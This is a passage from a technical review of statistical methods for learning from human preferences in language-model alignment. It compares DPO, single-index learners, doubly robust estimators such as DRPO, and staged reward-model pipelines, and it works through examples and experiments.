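The constant $\beta^*$ only stretches or compresses the curve $\Phi^*$ horizontally. Since $\Phi^*$ is already unknown, replacing it with the rescaled curve $\Psi^*$ adds no new unknown, and the developer can estimate $\Psi^*$ without estimating $\beta^*$ separately.

If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, some setting of the language model's parameters produces exactly the index $t^*$. The preferences then follow what econometricians call a single-index model, in which the prompt and the two responses, however complicated, affect the choice only through one number, which the policy determines. This formulation uses neither a reward model nor a logistic curve.

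When the choice curve is left unspecified, the choice data can't determine the scale of the index, because doubling every log ratio and stretching the curve to twice its width leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The developer can use the KL budget to recover the scale. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal log ratios rose by 1 at each step and the policy's KL divergence was 0.32. If a learner returned log ratios that rose by 2 at each step, a developer with a budget of 0.32 would find that halving them uses the budget exactly and recovers the optimal policy.

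This recalibration needs prompts but no labels. Kallus proves that the error it adds shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of prompts. For long texts, computing the exact rescaled policy would require a sum over all possible continuations. Kallus instead blends the next-token scores of the trained and reference models, an approximation that works well while the two models stay close.

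### How comparisons can reveal the curve

If every prompt had only two possible responses, comparisons could not determine both the unknown rewards and the unknown curve, because a different curve could offset any increasing distortion of the leads. With three responses A, B and C, the lead of C over A must equal the lead of B over A plus the lead of C over B. Suppose B beats A in 56% of comparisons, C beats B in 56%, and C beats A in 94%. Then a win rate of 94% must correspond to exactly twice the lead that 56% does, whatever the curve. Kallus proves that enough such triples, at enough different leads, determine the index up to its scale. The condition concerns which pairs could occur in the data, so annotators need not label all three pairs for any one prompt.

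The argument assumes that the same curve applies to every prompt and every pair of responses. If annotators are decisive about arithmetic and hesitant about poetry, an 80% win rate corresponds to a different lead in each case. In the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Charles Manski studied a weaker model, in which the curve can vary as long as the better option wins more than half the time. Kallus explains that under this model we can learn from the data which response is better, but generally not by how much unless the index is very simple. A policy could still learn to rank the responses correctly, but the data would not determine how it should allocate its budget.

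A further problem arises when the log odds of preference are not a difference between two scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO in this case. Allowing a different choice curve sometimes solves the problem. In the example with three responses, the log odds are 0.24, 0.24 and 2.76. The first two do not add up to the third, but rewards of 0, 1 and 2 explain the win rates perfectly under the right curve. However, no increasing curve can explain preferences that form a cycle.

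### Three ways to fit the index

Kallus's profiled learner follows a method that Stephen Cosslett proposed in 1983. For each candidate policy, it finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed labels most probable, then scores the policy by how probable the labels are under that curve. A simple algorithm finds the curve. It sorts the pairs by their index, marks each with 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and averages neighbouring values wherever they would otherwise fall. For example, five sorted pairs with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 get fitted probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses the same step to rate players, alternating between estimating the ratings and fitting the curve.

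Kallus proves that the profiled learner is consistent, meaning that the error in its policy goes to zero as the data grow, provided that the policy class is not too rich and the identification condition holds. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how much data a developer would need. The learner is also harder to optimize with gradient methods, because a small change in the policy can make pairs swap places in the sorted list and abruptly change the fitted curve.

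The orthogonalised learner adapts the 1993 estimator of Roger Klein and Richard Spady. It estimates the curve with a smooth regression of how often the first response wins at each value of the index. "Orthogonalised" refers to its low sensitivity to errors in that regression. For any given policy, the true win rate at each index value is the curve that maximises the likelihood, and the likelihood changes little near its maximum. Halving the regression's error therefore cuts the resulting loss of likelihood to about a quarter. If the curve is smooth enough, its estimation error does not affect, to leading order, how fast the policy improves, but a basic kernel regression on a rougher curve can still slow that improvement.

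How fast the policy improves depends on how rich the policy class is. If the class behaves as though it had $v$ free parameters, the error in the index shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$. For richer classes, Kallus uses an exponent $p$ such that the logarithm of the number of indices distinguishable at resolution $\epsilon$ grows no faster than $\epsilon^{-p}$. For small $p$, the error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2+p)}$.

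This learner's likelihood cannot distinguish an index from its negative, because the regression may slope downwards as well as upwards. A policy built on the negative would favour the worst responses. Kallus therefore chooses the sign afterwards by checking whether the index correlates positively with the labels.

The ranking learner does not estimate the choice curve. Any increasing curve preserves order, so a pair in which the first response won should tend to have a higher index than a pair in which it lost. The learner compares winning pairs with losing pairs and maximises the share of comparisons ranked in the right order, known as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Aaron Han introduced this approach for linear indices in 1987.

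The ranking learner's proved rate has the same form as the orthogonalised learner's for simple policy classes, but it can be far worse for rich ones. In a case with $p=2$ where Kallus can compare the two directly, the error bounds shrink like $n^{-1/4}$ for the orthogonalised learner and $n^{-1/12}$ for the ranking learner, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the first and 4,096 times as much for the second. These are worst-case guarantees, so either method may do better.

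Counting correctly ordered pairs gives no gradient, so the practical version uses a logistic loss instead. Let $s_i$ be the winner's log ratio minus the loser's in pair $i$. DPO with $\beta=1$ averages $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ over the pairs, while this version averages $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$ over pairs of pairs. A developer could add it to a DPO codebase with little effort. But the logistic loss reintroduces a logistic curve, and the theorem about the ranking learner does not cover this version. Known results can extend the theorem to it, but with a much weaker worst-case guarantee.

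### What the classical efficiency results cover

The econometricians proved stronger results than Kallus does, but for much simpler indices. When the index is a weighted sum of a few variables, as in the commuter example, Klein and Spady's estimator reaches the efficiency bound that Cosslett derived. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that Han's ranking estimator converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and has an approximately normal distribution in large samples. Its variance is generally above the bound, so ranking loses some information even in this simple case.

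None of this automatically applies to a language model with billions of parameters. Kallus's theorems for flexible policies establish consistency for the profiled learner and rates for the other two, but not that any of the three reaches an efficiency bound. They assume exact optimisation, which gradient descent on a neural network does not provide. They also assume a finite set of responses, each with a reference probability that is either zero or above some fixed floor. For responses hundreds of tokens long, that floor would be extremely small.

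The rates also do not contradict Swamy and colleagues' argument, because they depend on the richness of the policy class and do not improve when the true reward is simple. If judging is much easier to learn than writing, a staged learner could still need far less data than any of these three.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Kallus simulated each prompt as a list of 20 random numbers and gave it ten possible responses. A small neural network with random weights served as the ideal policy and defined the reward. The trained policies had the same architecture, so the policy class contained the ideal policy. Each run used 1,000 preference pairs, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The labels came from the average of two logistic curves. Kallus varied each curve's distance from zero between 0, which gives an ordinary logistic curve, and 1.5, which gives the curve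 in the table.

With the logistic curve, all the methods earned a high average reward at a KL budget of 0.2. As the choice curve moved further from the logistic, DPO's reward fell. The logistic version of the ranking learner did well under small shifts but also declined under larger ones. The profiled learner's reward stayed roughly constant. The orthogonalised learner earned the most at every setting, including the logistic one, where DPO's assumption was correct.

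The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model generated two responses of at most 128 tokens to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses, and Kallus turned the score differences into random labels using the same family of shifted curves. The learners received the labels but not the scores. The same reward model then evaluated the trained policies.

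Similarly, the methods performed about equally under a logistic curve, and DPO did worse relative to the others as the curve departed from it. But the order among the new learners changed. The profiled and orthogonalised learners were noisy, even with a small share of the logistic curve mixed in for stability, and the ranking version was the steadiest. Training lasted only 25 optimiser updates, with four repetitions and 64 evaluation prompts per policy, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

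This experiment used a reward model as the ground truth, so it tests robustness to the link function, not agreement with people. It cannot show whether real annotators depart from the logistic curve, or by how much, which a developer would need to know before deciding whether an unstable learner is worth using. Neither experiment included a staged pipeline, so the gains are only over DPO, which is another direct method.

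### Observed behaviour as a pseudo-reward

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the data are people's actions instead of their comparisons. An analyst sees what a decision-maker does in each situation but not the rewards behind it, and wants to know how much better or worse the decision-maker would fare under a different policy.

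They assume that the decision-maker follows a softmax rule, choosing actions with higher long-run reward more often but never with certainty. The simplest case has one decision. In situation $s$ the decision-maker picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ proportional to $e^{r(a,s)}$, so

$$\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=r(a,s)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{r(a',s)}.$$

The log probability of an action is therefore its reward minus a constant for the situation. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The decision-maker picks them with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whose logarithms are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. A policy that chooses uniformly at random earns an average reward of 1, and one that always chooses the last action earns 2. If we use log probabilities in place of rewards, these averages become −1.41 and −0.41. Both are too low by 2.41, but the difference between the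 policies is still 1.

The result extends to sequences of decisions. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one, the log probability becomes

$$\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=r(a,s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid a,s\big]-V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $V$ now includes future rewards. Added up over time, the $V$ term that enters at one step cancels against the one subtracted at the next. Only $-V$ at the starting point survives, and that is the same for every policy. van der Laan and colleagues therefore call the log of the behaviour policy a pseudo-reward. It gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, although infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well.

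The conditions are demanding. The analyst must know the discount factor, and the pattern of behaviour must stay the same over time. Every action must have a probability above some fixed minimum in every situation, and the compared policies must face the same environment and discount factor as the observed decision-maker. Preference training uses people's choices between two responses. Applied to text, this method would instead use what people write, and the softmax rule would have to describe how they write.

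To estimate a single number, such as a difference in value, van der Laan and colleagues construct an estimator that reaches the efficiency bound without a separately specified reward model. It starts from flexible estimates of the behaviour and of how one situation leads to the next, then adds a correction that removes the leading bias. The theorem requires these estimates to converge fast enough. In a simulation with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in a fixed policy's value from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs.

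The pseudo-reward alone is not enough to calculate the level of a policy's value, the reward of a particular action, or, in general, how policies compare under new dynamics or a new discount factor. These require an actual reward, so the analyst has to add a normalisation, an assumption that picks one reward function from all those that fit. A common choice sets the reward of one reference action to zero in every situation.

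The researchers used 731 episodes of acute illness to estimate what would happen if employed people could not visit a doctor during the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no normalisation, the pseudo-reward gave an estimated increase in value of 0.38. The value can rise under a restriction because it leaves out the random influences on people's choices. Normalising the reward of working without a visit to zero gave values of −1.31 without the restriction and −0.92 with it, a difference of 0.39. The estimated change hardly depended on the normalisation, but the individual rewards depended heavily on the assumed discount factor. The estimated reward for staying home without a visit at the start of the illness rose from 0.18 with a factor of 0.90 to 0.86 with a factor of 0.99.

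### What a developer can do without

A developer who wants one policy, for one reference model and one KL budget, can in principle estimate it without a reward model or a known choice curve. This requires preferences that some reward could explain, a choice curve that all the comparisons share, and a policy class that contains the best policy. A staged pipeline could also learn the curve, using an explicit reward model's output as the index instead of the policy's log ratios. The single-index argument does not show that the direct pipeline is more accurate, and some efficient estimators use a preference model to reach the efficiency bound.

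The case for doing without a reward weakens when a developer plans to reuse the reward in new conditions, because that requires knowing more about it than choosing a single policy does. Van der Laan and colleagues' pseudo-reward ranks policies correctly in the environment that produced the behaviour, but a change in that environment can alter the correct ranking in ways the behaviour does not determine.

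## Efficient estimators that keep the reward model as an auxiliary

Kallus's learners don't use a reward model, but an estimator can use one and still be efficient. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reach the efficiency bound for a related quantity by fitting a preference model and then correcting it with the human labels.

### The probability of beating the reference policy

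Their target is the probability that people prefer a response from a policy $\pi$ to one from the reference policy:

$$p^*(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^*(x,y,y')\big],$$

where $g^*(x,y,y')$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The definition involves no reward, so it makes sense even when preferences are circular. If the Bradley-Terry model does hold, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest $p^*$, provided that the policy class contains it.

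Each item of data has a prompt, two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ drawn independently from the reference policy, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The reference policy is therefore also the source of the labelled responses. Developers do not always know its probabilities. Another company's model or a mixture of models may have generated the responses, and the developer then has to estimate the probabilities, for example by fine-tuning a model on the responses.

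### Three ways to estimate it

The plug-in estimator replaces $g^*$ with a fitted preference model $\hat g$. It samples new responses from $\pi$, uses $\hat g$ to estimate how likely each is to beat the responses in the dataset, and averages the estimates. If the preference model is wrong, adding more prompts does not remove the error.

The importance-weighted estimator uses the labels and no preference model. It gives each response the weight $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so a response that the new policy writes twice as often as the reference policy counts double, and it averages

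$$\tfrac12\big[w(Y_1)\,Z+w(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

This is correct on average if the reference probabilities in the weights are correct.

Xu and colleagues combine the two by averaging

$$\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,Y_a)\big]+\tfrac12\big[w(Y_1)-w(Y_2)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(x,Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second is a correction based on the residual, the difference between the human label and the preference model's prediction. If the preference model is right, the residuals average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the weighted residuals average to the negative of the plug-in estimate's error, so adding them cancels the error. The estimator is consistent when either the preference model or the weights are right, a property called double robustness. Statisticians first developed such estimators for missing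 data and treatment effects, where one model predicts a patient's outcome and the other predicts who receives the treatment.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A beats B with probability 0.8, and a response compared with itself wins with probability 0.5. The new policy picks A with probability 0.9. Against the reference policy, A wins with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.35, so the new policy's true value is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62.

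Now suppose the preference model has learned nothing and always returns 0.5, so the plug-in estimate is 0.50. With the right reference probabilities, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Half of the pairs contain one A and one B, and in those pairs A's win rate is 0.3 higher than the model predicts. The correction is ½ × ½ × 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.62. The table shows large-sample results, including cases where the reference probabilities are also wrong.

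| Assumed reference probabilities of A and B | Plug-in | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

If the preference model were right, the last column would be 0.62 in every row. When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be the most accurate of the three (second row) or the least accurate (third row). In the third row, the correction has the wrong sign because the developer believes the new policy picks A less often than the reference policy does.

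Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call this failure double fragility and argue that researchers should expect both models to be somewhat wrong. They limit the correction so that the final estimate stays between the two simpler estimates, give or take a small margin that shrinks as the data grow. In the third row, this would raise the estimate from 0.42 to 0.50 minus the margin. But in the second row, it would pull the better estimate of 0.55 back towards 0.50.

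In the same example, when the reference probabilities are known, importance weighting is already correct on average, but its variance per labelled pair is 0.146. The doubly robust estimator has a variance of 0.062 with a correct preference model, so importance weighting needs about 2.3 times as many labels for the same precision. Even with the useless model that always predicts 0.5, the doubly robust estimator's variance is only 0.066.

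### When the estimator is efficient

Let $e_g$ be the typical error of the preference model and $e_{\text{ref}}$ the typical relative error of the reference probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimator's mean squared error equals the efficiency bound plus three terms, of order $e_g/n$, $e_{\text{ref}}/n$ and $e_g^2e_{\text{ref}}^2$. The bound shrinks like $1/n$, so the first two terms become negligible relative to it as the models improve. The third term is a squared bias, which becomes negligible only if the product $e_g e_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

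The estimator therefore reaches the bound when both errors go to zero and their product shrinks fast enough. Errors that both shrink like $n^{-0.3}$ meet this condition, as do errors of $n^{-0.1}$ and $n^{-0.45}$. This tolerance matters because the errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem also assumes that the response weights are bounded and that both models come from data other than the labels used for the estimate, which a developer can arrange by splitting the dataset.

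These conditions are stricter than those for double robustness. A developer who knows the reference policy exactly gets a consistent estimate with any preference model, but reaches the bound only if that model converges to the truth. Importance weighting alone ignores what a preference model can predict about the labels, and the example shows how much more data it needs as a result.

Efficiency theory therefore gives no general reason to discard the preference model. The model is a nuisance in the statistical sense, but the best estimator in this case still fits it and corrects for its errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the method among one-stage approaches, which it describes as fitting no separate reward model. This is misleading, because one version of the method uses the same reward model as the PPO run it is compared with.

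However, the theorem is about evaluating one fixed policy. It doesn't prove that training with this estimator finds the best policy with the fewest possible labels.

### Regret bounds for three methods

Xu and colleagues train a policy by maximising the doubly robust estimate minus a KL penalty, a method they call doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). They measure success by regret, the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best policy, excluding the KL penalty. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model, they derive the following upper bounds on regret, up to constant factors, where $v$ measures the richness of the policy class, $e_r$ is the error of the reward model, and $c$ is a positive constant.

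| Method | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+e_{\text{ref}}\,e_r$ |
| PPO-based | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+e_r$ |
| DPO-based | $e^{-c/\beta}+\sqrt{v/n}/\beta+e_{\text{ref}}$ |

If the reward error is 0.2 and the reference error is 0.1, the last terms are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the Bradley-Terry model, a bound like the first still holds for the shortfall in $p^*$, with $e_g$ in place of $e_r$.

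These are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound need not have lower regret on a given problem. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that the PPO and DPO bounds are tight. The terms in $\sqrt{v/n}$ match lower bounds proved by Nika and colleagues. With a linear reward and normally distributed prompts, PPO's regret also grows in proportion to the reward error. The terms are therefore unavoidable in some settings but not all.

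The comparison also depends on the constants. If the weights can be as large as $W$, DRPO's last term gains a factor of $W$ in the proofs, while PPO's gains only $\sqrt W$. With weights of up to 100, the 0.02 and 0.2 above both become 2, so DRPO loses its advantage in that term. DRPO's $\sqrt{v/n}$ term also grows with $W$, whereas PPO's does not.

The comparison with DPO depends on how much the developer knows about the source of the responses. If the developer's own reference model generated them, $e_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the term vanishes for DPO as well. Even with an incorrect reference policy, DPO can learn the true reward from enough labels if its policy class can express that reward relative to the incorrect reference. The proof assumes only that the class can express it relative to the correct one.

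### Testing the estimator on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a task in which a language model continues the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier acted as the judge, so the researchers knew the true preference probabilities. For a model with 125 million parameters, the DPO-trained policy beat the reference policy with a probability of 0.681, which the estimators had to recover from labelled pairs.

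For a wrong preference model, the researchers used random numbers between 0 and 1. For a wrong reference policy, they used the base model before fine-tuning. They repeated the test with a model of 7 billion parameters, with these mean squared errors:

| Models supplied to the estimator | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
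| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

Getting one model right helps a great deal, and getting both right helps far more. But the second row doesn't fit the theory well. With the right reference policy, six times as much data should cut the error to about a sixth, yet it fell only by a third and had almost stopped falling by 3,000 pairs. A likely reason is that the researchers capped the weights at 100 in this case, and a cap brings back bias whenever the preference model is wrong.

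### Training on summaries and dialogue

DRPO samples two or three new responses per prompt from the current policy and raises the probability of those the preference model favours. It also adjusts the probabilities of the human-labelled responses in proportion to the gap between the human label and the preference model's prediction. If the preference model gave the winner a 95% chance, the label hardly changes the policy, but if it gave the winner a low chance, the label changes the policy a lot.

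The summarisation test used forum posts from the TL;DR dataset and a policy of about 1 billion parameters. The reference model was trained on a filtered subset of the data, so it didn't match the source of the labelled responses. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and was instructed to favour shorter ones that kept the main idea. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model clearly beat PPO and DPO. Its win rate against other direct methods ranged from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. The IPO result is striking because IPO and DRPO have the same objective in the limit of unlimited data.

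For dialogue, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, whose labels are probably noisier than the Bradley-Terry model allows. DRPO beat PPO in 57% of comparisons when both used the same Bradley-Terry reward model, again according to GPT-4o-mini. This version of DRPO roughly tied with DPO, and a version with a more general preference model did best. On the broader instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the more general version performed about as well as DPO variants designed for noisy labels and better than the other methods.

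The comparisons with DPO and its variants do not isolate the effect of double robustness. DRPO also samples new responses and scores them with a separately trained model, which was enough to beat DPO without any correction in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues. The 57% result against PPO is more informative because both methods used the same reward model, but they also differed in objective and training details. No experiment removed only the correction. The DRPO researchers also tuned PPO's settings but left the DPO-type methods at their defaults.

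### Coverage and long responses

The correction can only use responses that the reference policy could have generated. If the new policy often generates a response that the reference policy never would, no labelled pair contains it, and the estimate for it comes entirely from the preference model.

Long responses cause trouble well before that point, because the weight of a response is a product over its tokens. The summaries could have up to 128 tokens. If a policy makes each of 128 tokens 1% more likely, the summary gets a weight of 3.6, and at 5% the weight is over 500. A few pairs can then dominate the average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 in training.

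Clipping the importance weights keeps DRPO's training stable but weakens its double robustness. A correct preference model still gives a consistent estimate, because its residuals average to zero under any weights, but a correct reference policy alone no longer does. In practice, DRPO therefore relies more on its preference model than the term "doubly robust" suggests.

For some policies, a developer can avoid the product over tokens. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, where the weight of a response depends only on its rank. If a fraction $F$ of the reference model's responses score lower than a given response, and exact repeats are rare, that response's weight is about $NF^{N-1}$. A developer can estimate $F$ without token probabilities by sampling more responses from the reference model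 and counting how many score lower.

The corrected estimator combines these weights with a reward estimate and a correction from observed outcomes. In a simulation with a deliberately flawed reward estimate, the plug-in value was off by 0.049 at $N=8$ and by 0.369 at $N=256$, while the corrected value was off by 0.001 and 0.003. However, the corrected 95% confidence interval widened from 0.052 at $N=8$ to 0.455 at $N=256$, because almost all the weight then falls on roughly the top 2% of responses, and a dataset contains few of them. The plug-in interval was only 0.004 wide at $N=256$ and never contained the true value.

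### Preference models that are not rewards

The efficient estimator needs the probability that one response beats another. A Bradley-Terry reward model computes this probability from the difference in the responses' scores, but any model that compares two responses will work. The general preference model in the dialogue experiment can even represent circular preferences.

An AI judge can also serve as the auxiliary model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from a judge's preferences and correct them with weighted residuals from a smaller set of human labels. Their estimator of $p^*$ reaches the efficiency bound if the AI-labelled set is much larger than the human-labelled one, the judge's error goes to zero, and the product of errors meets a similar condition. If an off-the-shelf judge is persistently biased toward long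 answers, its error does not go to zero. The human labels can still remove this bias if the weights are correct, but the estimator's variance stays above the bound.

Xia and colleagues also apply the correction to DPO. They calculate the DPO loss on the judge's labels, use the human-labelled pairs to estimate how much the judge's mistakes distort it, and subtract that estimate. In a test on film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture beat the starting model in 83.9% of comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the corrected version and 96.1% for DPO with every label correct. The "human" labels came from GPT-4o-mini, and random flips are easier to handle than a judge's consistent bias.

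This version of DPO uses the judge as a preference model. It has no reinforcement learning stage or separate reward model, though its policy still defines an implicit reward. The efficiency results support keeping a model of people's comparisons, but that model doesn't have to score responses one at a time.

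## What happens when a model is wrong or data are scarce

The two pipelines are equivalent only if the model classes contain the truth and labels are unlimited. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when either assumption fails. They judge a policy by its value, the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

### Four combinations of models

With unlimited labels and exact optimisation, the better pipeline depends on which model class, reward or policy, contains its target.

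| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both pipelines find the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy, but the staged pipeline may not |
| Policy class does not | The staged pipeline finds the best available policy, but DPO may not | Either can win, and they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

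If the policy class contains the optimal policy, that policy minimises the DPO loss, and a weak reward model hurts only the staged pipeline. If the reward class contains the true reward, the staged pipeline's second stage maximises the true objective over the available policies. DPO instead selects the available policy whose log ratios best predict the labels. When no available policy can predict them all, the one DPO selects may not score highest on the true objective.

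### A policy that can only lean one way

Shi and colleagues show this with a problem that has three responses. Suppose they are a formal answer, a casual answer, and one that clumsily mixes the two styles. The formal and casual answers each have a reward of 12, and the mixed one has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. The language model has one adjustable number, its lean $x$, which ranges from −4 to 4. Its probabilities for the formal, casual and mixed answers are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. It can make either the formal or the casual answer more likely than the mixed one, but not both at once.

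DPO leaves this policy unchanged. Favoring formal answers would fit the labels in which formal beats mixed, but contradict those in which casual beats mixed or ties with formal. These effects cancel out at $x=0$ for any reward size and any $\beta$. The resulting policy has a value of 8.

The staged pipeline learns the true reward and then searches for the lean with the highest value. Leaning fully towards formal answers gives them a probability of 0.87, the mixed answer 0.12 and the casual one 0.02. This policy has a value of 9.9, and leaning fully towards casual answers is just as good. The advantage disappears under a strong KL penalty. When the reward is less than three times $\beta$, the reference policy is best and the pipelines produce the same result.

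Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score the mixed answer halfway between the formal and casual ones. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the staged policy stays at the reference, with a value of 8. DPO splits nearly all the probability between the formal and casual answers and reaches a value of 11.6.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too weak than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to represent the $Q$ values that Swamy and colleagues describe. This is a reason to expect some cases that favour the staged pipeline, but it does not show how common those cases are in large models.

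When the reward class and the policy class are both too weak, small details can decide whether the staged pipeline or DPO does better. In one construction, the good answers have a reward of 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the only available reward function wrongly ranks the mixed answer above the casual one. This error makes the policy lean towards formal answers, and the staged pipeline beats DPO 0.73 to 0.67. In another, the reward class is richer than the rewards the policy can express, and the reward model learns the right order but doubles the gaps between rewards. The staged policy then leans about twice as far as DPO's and does worse.

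Shi and colleagues conclude that the pipeline with the better reward, explicit or implicit, produces the better policy. "Better" cannot just mean more accurate at predicting preferences, because in the construction where the staged pipeline produces the better policy, its reward predicts the labels less accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

### When fresh comparisons help DPO

Online DPO samples new pairs from the changing policy and collects new preference labels for them, which affects how much each kind of error matters.

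Suppose the formal answer has a reward of 24, the casual one 12 and the mixed one 0, and the reward model has the same limits as the policy. The best policy now leans fully towards formal answers. Ordinary DPO settles on a lean of only about 1.5, because the labels in which casual beats mixed push it towards casual answers. The staged pipeline settles on the same lean, and both reach a value of 15.6. With online DPO, a policy that leans formal writes fewer casual answers, so comparisons between casual and mixed answers become rarer. Its lean reaches the limit of 4, for a value of 20.3.

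Online DPO has a data advantage in this comparison because it gets labels for its own responses, while the reward model learns only from the reference policy's responses. Retraining the reward model on the new labels might produce a similar gain.

Online DPO cannot help in the original example, where formal and casual answers are equally good. If the policy leans formal, its implicit reward rates formal answers far above casual ones, but the new labels show a tie. Correcting this error pushes the policy back to the middle between the two styles. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens even with PILAF, a sampling scheme meant to make online DPO's updates match those of the true objective. The match is close only when the implicit reward is already near the true reward, and it can fail when rewards are large or the policy cannot represent them.

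### Tests with a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

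The staged pipeline beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to a particularly weak reward model. When neither was weak, the staged pipeline's advantage grew as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4, in line with the PILAF analysis.

In the runs with a strong reward model, the staged pipeline used the true reward instead of learning it. The experiment therefore shows the effects of a good or bad reward model, but not how likely a developer is to get a good one from real labels.

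### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, one may take more labels to learn than the other. Swamy and colleagues suggested that a simple reward can be easier to learn than the policy it implies. Shi and colleagues prove this for a case they constructed.

The policy is difficult to get right because each token's probability must account for what could follow. Suppose two openings earn no reward by themselves. After opening A, the reference model's continuations earn 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after opening B they always earn 1. With $\beta=1$, the continuation is worth $\log\big((1+e^2)/2\big)=1.43$ after A and 1 after B. The optimal policy therefore raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 1.5, even though the average reward is 1 after both.

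In the proof, each response has two tokens. The first token has $d$ features, and only $k$ of them directly affect its reward, so the reward is sparse. Shi and colleagues choose the second token's features so that the value of the continuation depends on many features of the first. The reward model then has only $k$ nonzero weights to find for the first token, while the policy's weights can all be nonzero.

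The bounds here apply to the average squared error in the reward differences between paired responses. With $n$ labels and $d$ features, $k$ of them relevant, the error of the best sparse reward model is at most of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10 million labels, these expressions are 0.0000069 and 0.0001. Ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many labels for the same error.

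Real rewards may be less sparse than this. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model could rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of the features in a frozen network. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the advantage to a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

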